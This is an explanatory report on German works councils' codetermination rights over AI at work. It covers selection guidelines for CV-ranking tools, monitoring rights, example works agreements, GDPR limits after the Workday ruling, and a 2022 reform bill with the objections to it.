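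The council's stronger right is in §95(1), which requires an employer to get the council's consent before using selection guidelines. If the two sides cannot agree, only the employer can call in the conciliation committee. The council cannot make an employer adopt guidelines.

In workplaces with more than 500 employees, however, §95(2) lets the council demand guidelines on the professional and personal requirements and social considerations for selection decisions. If the employer refuses, the council can go to the committee. The threshold applies to each workplace, so a company with two separate sites of 300 employees each does not reach it.

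§95(2a), added in 2021, applies both paragraphs to guidelines drawn up with AI. Most lawyers, including the guest lawyer at the institute's conference, regard it as a clarification. Before 2021, a points table for choosing between candidates already needed the council's consent, whether the personnel manager or an outside consultant had written it, and there was no good reason to treat a computer's table differently. According to the federal government's explanatory memorandum, however, §95(2a) also covers guidelines that an AI application draws up on its own, so an employer cannot avoid the consent requirement by arguing that the criteria came from the machine.

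The wording does not settle whether a learned ranking model is a guideline. The vendor trains the model on past applications and hiring decisions, and it then scores each new CV but may never produce a list of criteria. The employer can argue that nobody has drawn up any rules, that the vendor built the model, and that recruiters remain free to ignore the score.

On the other hand, the model weighs the same features in the same way for every applicant, just as a points table does. If employers could avoid §95 by leaving the weights inside the software, they would need the least consent for the least transparent tools. Covington says §95 may apply where AI is used to establish or apply guidelines, for example in a tool that filters employees for redundancy. A general assistant such as Copilot, which answers questions and summarises texts, would typically not trigger it.

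Much should depend on how the employer uses the score. If 300 people apply for ten jobs and recruiters read only the 40 best-ranked CVs, the model has rejected 260 people by general criteria, and it is hard to call those criteria anything but a guideline. If the recruiters read all 300 and use the ranking only to decide where to start, the employer has a much better case that the criteria are not a guideline.

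Even a council with a clear right to consent may have to approve criteria that nobody can state. On the podcast, Klengel reported the view of the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, a contributor to *KI im Betrieb*, that AI is unsuitable for value judgements because it cannot justify them and people cannot trace how it reached them. Klengel concluded that employers should not use AI to make personnel decisions, or perhaps even to prepare them. The BetrVG does not ban this, but a council can withhold its consent for the reasons Zweig gives.

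### The same CV-ranking tool in workplaces of 400 and 600

Suppose two employers buy this tool for external hiring, one for a workplace with 400 employees and the other for a workplace with 600.

In a workplace with 400 employees, the council's position depends on whether the model counts as a guideline. If it does, the employer needs the council's consent or a ruling by the committee to use it. If it does not, the council has no say under §95 and cannot demand rules that would restrict the tool. The employer can also end the dispute by dropping the ranking and letting recruiters decide case by case.

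Because there are 600 employees, the council does not have to settle the model's legal nature. It can demand guidelines on which qualifications count and how much, and take the matter to the committee if necessary. The employer would then have to follow those guidelines in its selection, and a ranking based on other criteria would be of little use.

In both workplaces the monitoring right may still apply because of the recruiters. If the tool records how many CVs each recruiter opens and how often they depart from the ranking, it is suitable for monitoring their performance, and the council can block it until there is an agreement. However, this right exists to protect the recruiters and gives the council no direct say over how the model treats applicants. Applicants who already work for the company are employees, so a ranking that processes data on their performance could trigger the right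 for them too.

If either employer uses an unapproved guideline, the council has to seek an injunction against the guideline, because refusing consent to individual personnel decisions is unlikely to work. In *Versetzung* (2024), decided on 24 September, the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that using selection guidelines without the council's prior approval is not a breach of law that entitles the council to refuse a transfer under §99(2) no. 1. The decision concerned a transfer, but the same provision governs hiring. Once the council has agreed to guidelines, §99(2) no. 2 lets it refuse a hiring that violates them.

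## Negotiating the agreement, and the rights the institute wants added

If the employer needs the council's consent, the two sides usually put the terms in a works agreement. Some large companies have a framework agreement that sets the procedure for all AI systems, and they add a shorter agreement for each system they introduce.

Däubler described one such framework agreement on the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's podcast in August 2025. In the negotiations, he had advised the central works council, which represents the employees at all of a company's sites. He did not name the company or say how the agreement had worked since, but he explained what its main clauses were for.

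### The clauses in Däubler's agreement

The council wanted a say before the company spent any money, so under the agreement the company should buy an AI system only when the council knows exactly what the system can do and what its use would lead to, and has agreed to the purchase. Däubler's reason is that once a company has paid a large sum for a system, a council finds it extremely hard to object that the product can do far too much and must stay switched off. Sometimes the employer doesn't know all the functions either, because the vendor hasn't spelled them out, and the clause gives the employer a reason to ask before signing.

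This goes further than the statute, according to *Rechtspolitische Vorschläge zur Weiterentwicklung des BetrVG* (Benecke 2026), an Augsburg law professor's slides for a forum in Berlin. Benecke writes that §87 gives the council no say over whether the company uses AI or which vendor it chooses. A council could dispute the first point, because the monitoring right covers the "introduction" of a device. If Benecke is right, a conciliation committee could not force a purchase clause on an unwilling employer, so the council would have to persuade the employer or offer something in return. Däubler says only that his side managed this reasonably well.

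The clause also does not cover AI that comes into use without a purchase. Däubler himself warns that companies may quietly add AI to systems they already have, and employees can open free accounts. Detlef Gerst of IG Metall cites a 2025 survey in which works councils reported AI in 27 per cent of workplaces, and another study in which 62 per cent of employees said they used it. The surveys measured different things, and large workplaces account for more employees, but some of the gap probably comes from AI that no employer ordered. A safer clause would also require consent before the company switches on a new AI function in existing software.

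Another clause bars the employer from using AI to monitor employees, even indirectly. In Däubler's examples of indirect monitoring, software could use missed office parties, refused overtime and critical remarks to estimate who is likely to resign or strike, a purpose few employers would announce. It could also use records of who emails whom to guess which employees are dispensable. A clause that bans only "performance monitoring" might not cover either use.

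Däubler thinks AI-supported monitoring is lawful only in extreme cases anyway, because the Federal Constitutional Court requires a special justification for it, such as a danger to life. He appears to mean the court's 2023 judgment on software that links police databases. That judgment concerned the state, and a labour court would have to extend it to private employers, so a council is better off with the clause. Even with the clause, an employer who breaks the agreement may still be able to use the monitoring results in a dismissal case, because the Federal Labour Court held in 2023 that employer and council cannot create a ban on evidence that goes beyond the rules of court procedure.

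The agreement has detailed rules on assistance systems for employees who are blind or have difficulty moving. Without these rules, a council that had negotiated mainly about dangers might block the tools that some of its colleagues need most. But such tools can reveal a lot about a person's health, and a camera that describes a room to a blind employee also films everybody else in it. Permission to use these tools therefore needs its own rules on who can see the data.

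The last clause deals with updates. The council's codetermination right extends to changes in a system, and Däubler says that a council that applied this literally would do nothing else. In practice, either the council simply agrees to the changes or the employer stops reporting them. Under his agreement, a committee of two AI experts from the council and two from management reviews every change. If any one of the four considers a change serious, it goes through the normal codetermination procedure. Otherwise, the committee approves it.

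Suppose the vendor of the parcel company's route-planning software sends two updates, one correcting the map of a new housing estate and the other adding a weekly list of the slowest drivers. The committee would pass the first, and a single member could stop the second. But the experts may not notice the list if the vendor describes it as "improved reporting" or switches it on remotely, so they need the vendor's change notes in advance and enough paid time to read them.

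Däubler says management understandably liked this clause. He did not think the council had made a mistake, because it could now concentrate on important matters. That seems right as long as one objection is enough for a referral. If the committee decided by majority, the two management members could block any referral by forcing a tie, and the council would in effect have given up part of its right.

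### What other companies have agreed

*KI und algorithmische Systeme verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen* (Grasy, Seibold and Klengel 2024) describes four companies that dealt with the same problems in different ways. Klengel wrote a legal chapter of the guide, and Jonas Grasy and Bettina Seibold, researchers at the IMU Institut in Stuttgart, wrote the rest.

In 2019, the employer at IBM's German holding company wanted to introduce software worldwide that suggests pay rises to managers. The talks with the group works council on a pilot agreement were tough in places, and the council realised that it could not repeat them for every new application. It therefore negotiated a framework agreement with risk assessments, fixed procedures and requirements for the systems. It also brought an AI ethics board into the talks and insisted that a human take the final decision. The council's chair, Frank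 Remers, said the trick had been to quote the employer and IBM's own worldwide chief, since nobody could easily object to that.

Siemens' central works council developed "AI cards", standard profiles that show the council what each application does. They would help a council that has a purchase clause, because the clause is of little use if the information arrives as a 200-page manual. Mainly to save time, the council at Heidelberg Materials extended its existing procedures for other software to bots that automate office work.

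DuPont's central works council took a simpler approach and banned AI in Workday, a personnel management system. The council does not have to assess each function, and the rule is easy to explain to employees. The ban may be hard to maintain, though, if the vendor builds AI into ordinary functions and stops offering a version without it.

Grasy and Seibold interviewed council members, their advisers and union officials, but not management, and read the agreements and internal documents. They write that all four councils had earned the employer's acceptance and could push through their demands, so the cases show what a strong council in a big company can get. A council of three people in a workplace of 40 has neither IBM's in-house knowledge nor a specialist committee.

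Such a council can start from a model text with commentary, HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, which comes from a federally funded research project. It is also meant for employers and councils who have been in conflict, and argues that cooperation has practical advantages for them. IG Metall's *Künstliche Intelligenz* is a guide for councils and the union's workplace representatives on framework agreements.

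Bitkom, the digital industry's association, covers much of the same ground in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), but includes a section on when an AI works agreement is the right approach. An employer might prefer to add a page to an existing IT agreement. That can work for a translation tool, but an old agreement on log files and passwords will probably leave out most of what matters for a system that ranks employees. The paper gives about seven pages to data protection and three to labour law.

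### Limits on what the two sides can agree

Under §75(2) BetrVG, employer and council must protect the free development of employees' personalities, and they cannot agree to waive this duty. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down a conciliation committee's ruling that let an insurer record its claims handlers' work continuously and compare the figures. A council that gave in to pressure to accept constant scoring, for example in return for a bonus, would risk having its agreement struck down too.

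Data protection law now limits works agreements more strictly. German employers had long used these agreements as a legal basis for processing staff data, which §26(4) of the Federal Data Protection Act expressly allows. Article 88 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) permits national law and collective agreements to contain more specific rules for employment. On 19 December 2024, in a dispute over staff data that a German company had transferred to Workday (C-65/23), the EU Court of Justice held that such rules must also satisfy the GDPR's general provisions, including Article 5 on principles such as data minimisation, Article 6 on lawful grounds for processing and Article 9 on sensitive data such as health records. National courts must be able to review compliance in full.

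The ruling left lawyers arguing over whether a works agreement can still be a legal basis by itself. Slides from the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut's conference on 6 May 2025 quote two lawyers, Kleinmann and Lordt, who advise companies not to rely on the agreement alone but to add another ground from Article 6, such as the performance of a contract or the employer's legitimate interests.

According to the guest lawyer's slides, the agreement can still be enough. Article 6 permits processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation with a basis in EU or national law, and German law recognises works agreements as such a basis. The agreement must state the purpose of the processing, which many already do, and serve the public interest in a proportionate way. The lawyer thinks it meets the second condition if it satisfies Article 88's requirements for protecting employees' dignity and fundamental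 rights.

The first step seems to be the weak one. A works agreement usually allows the employer to process data but does not require it to. If the parcel company may analyse its drivers' routes but doesn't have to, the analysis is hard to call a legal obligation. The argument works better for data that the employer must process to carry out a duty in the agreement, such as checking that no driver gets more than a set number of stops.

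Two days after the conference, the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee in the Workday case €200 because the company had transferred more data than the works agreement allowed. He had dropped his objection to the transfer of data the agreement covered, so the court did not have to rule on whether the agreement complied with the GDPR.

In the meantime, it is safer to draft agreements for both readings. An agreement that lets the parcel company use vehicle locations during the shift for planning stops, requires the company to delete them after seven days and names a second legal ground has a good chance of holding up under either reading. One that permits "all available data for optimisation" will probably fail under both. Since the ruling, councils can also offer an employer less legal certainty about its data, which weakens their position in negotiations.

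The EU AI Act leaves more room for negotiation. Article 2(11), which leaves the BetrVG intact, also lets member states encourage or allow collective agreements that are more favourable to workers, and Klengel said on the podcast that works agreements can set a higher standard too. A council and an employer can therefore agree to ban a CV-ranking tool that the Act only regulates. They cannot agree to assess call-centre agents' work with software that reads emotions from their voices, because the Act prohibits it.

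### Jobs, workload and training

None of these clauses stops an employer from using AI to do the same work with fewer people. Däubler expects this to happen and guesses that of 1,000 translators today, perhaps ten will be left to look after the software. Klengel is less sure and points to a case from *KI im Betrieb* in which a chatbot took over answering questions about payslips. The clerk who had answered them moved on to difficult cases and to finding errors, and the quality of the work improved.

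The employer mostly decides whether the clerk gets the better job or loses the old one. Under §92a, the council can propose ways of safeguarding jobs, such as shorter hours or retraining, and the employer must discuss them and give reasons if it rejects them. Under §92, the employer must inform and consult the council on staff planning. The council has a stronger right under §97(2) if the employer changes the work so that employees' skills are no longer sufficient. It can then demand training and take the matter to the conciliation committee.

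Restructuring law (§111) also requires employers with more than 20 employees to negotiate over major changes, including fundamentally new working methods. Benecke writes that most lawyers think introducing AI regularly qualifies, though the change must be substantial, and the number of employees affected is an important sign of whether it is.

A company with 300 employees might introduce a customer-service chatbot and want to cut 15 of the 40 posts in the department. The monitoring right lets the council negotiate over the chat records of the staff who remain. If their work changes enough, the council can also insist on training for them. If the chatbot counts as a fundamentally new working method, the employer must also negotiate over the planned changes, and the council can force it to accept a social plan, which usually means severance pay. The council cannot force the employer to keep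 any of the 15 posts or to reduce the number of enquiries that each of the remaining 25 staff must handle.

Some works councils get concessions to which they have no legal right by linking them to matters that need the council's agreement. Benecke says that an employer can hardly use AI with any kind of monitoring function without a works agreement, so delay costs the employer money, and it may offer a job guarantee in return for a quick signature. But the employer can call in the conciliation committee, which may decide only the matters subject to codetermination.

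### The 2022 reform bill

In April 2022, Allgaier, Bolte and colleagues published a complete draft of a new BetrVG in *Betriebliche Mitbestimmung für das 21. Jahrhundert*. Reiner Hoffmann, then chair of the DGB, had initiated the group of academics and union lawyers. Klebe led it, and Wenckebach and Däubler were among its members.

On AI, the important changes concern subjects on which councils can now only advise:

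- Staffing levels: the council would have codetermination over staff planning and staffing levels in companies with more than 20 employees, partly to prevent excessive workloads.
- Safeguarding jobs: its right to make proposals would become a codetermination right in companies with more than 100 employees, except owner-managed ones.
- Training: it would have full codetermination and could start negotiations itself, whether or not the employer had changed anybody's work.
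- Work organisation and data protection: both would join the list in §87.
- Restructuring: the conciliation committee could decide whether a change goes ahead, and would have to consider its effects outside the company.

In the customer-service example, the council could take a dispute over the number of jobs to the committee. If the four or six members split evenly, the neutral chair would in practice decide how many people the company employs in that department.

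Some of the bill's less conspicuous provisions would fix problems with the clauses in Däubler's agreement. An employer would have to make sure that its contracts with outside firms leave room for codetermination, and contracts that prevented it would be void. A vendor could then hardly insist on keeping secrets from the council. Nobody could use knowledge gained in breach of the council's or an employee's rights, which would address the problem of evidence in dismissal cases. The bill would also let central and group councils agree on a framework and leave the details to local councils. According to Klebe's introduction, the Federal Labour Court used to allow this but has changed its case law.

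### Objections to the new rights

Benecke, a guest speaker from outside the institute, disagrees with the bill's basic assumption. She thinks works councils already have extensive rights on AI, but that they lack expertise and it is unclear exactly which systems count as AI. She would define AI in the statute and make experts easier to obtain. She sees no need for a special rule on AI in §111.

She is also sceptical about codetermination over whether a company introduces AI at all. She writes that most lawyers would probably see it as an interference with entrepreneurial freedom, and that it is probably unrealistic because the alternative may be the closure of the site. The second objection does not hold for every workplace, since a hospital or a parcel depot can't easily move abroad, though it can lose business to a competitor. The bill's right over staffing levels would let a company introduce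 the software and argue only about the consequences. Still, a right that lets an outside chair set the size of a department affects the same freedom, and a constitutional challenge would be very likely.

Benecke's remedy would not help the council in the customer-service example. Even if the council understood the chatbot perfectly and had a computer scientist to advise it, it would still have no say over the 15 jobs. Her diagnosis fits monitoring and personnel software much better than job losses.

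Employers, by contrast, want to restrict and speed up works council involvement in certain cases so that they can act more freely in crises and when restructuring, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026), a news agency report from September. Klebe's introduction to the bill cites an earlier article by the BDA's president, Rainer Dulger, whose headline pictured codetermination on a slow train. The bill addresses part of this complaint, since the committee's rulings would take effect at once, even if one side goes to court. But it would also send many more subjects to the committee, at the employer's expense, and the total delay would probably grow.

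How much delay councils cause now is less clear. Gerst reports that 45 per cent of works councils take no part in transformation projects, and an uninvolved council can hardly slow a project down. However, the figure comes from a union and provides no information about the councils that do take part. In a special issue on AI in February 2026, the DGB demanded new and clear rules on codetermination, but conceded that reliable studies of AI's actual effects on employees, companies and the quality of work were rare.

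The training right seems the easiest of the bill's proposals to defend. It would cost employers money, but it would not block a system or fix staff numbers, and employers need people who can use the systems they have bought. Until the law changes, councils must rely on their existing rights. In *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!*, a talk at the same forum as Benecke's, Kuttner (2026) advises them to get training for themselves and to use health and safety law as leverage.

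### Rules above the level of the company

The bill's new rights would not reach employees without a works council, who are the majority in the private sector. The bill is also meant to increase the number of councils. In companies with no central or group works council, for example, the employer would have to invite the staff to a meeting once a year and tell them that they can elect a council. But the employees would still have to decide to hold an election. A works agreement also binds only one employer, who may worry about competitors without one. This supports Klengel's call for standards beyond the single company. Under §77(3) BetrVG, works agreements may not regulate pay and other conditions that collective agreements normally cover, so unions or parliament would have to introduce the 30-hour week for everyone that Däubler suggested as an answer to shrinking work.

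Parliament has not taken up the bill. The coalition that governed in 2022 promised to develop codetermination further and to evaluate the 2021 Act. Klebe dismissed these promises as generalities. The next coalition has looked to unions and employers' associations for proposals, and by July 2026 the law had not changed.

In December 2026, *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported that the two confederations had agreed on a joint position on AI's opportunities for the economy, but not on the role of codetermination. If the coalition still wants to change the law on codetermination, it will have to choose between their positions.
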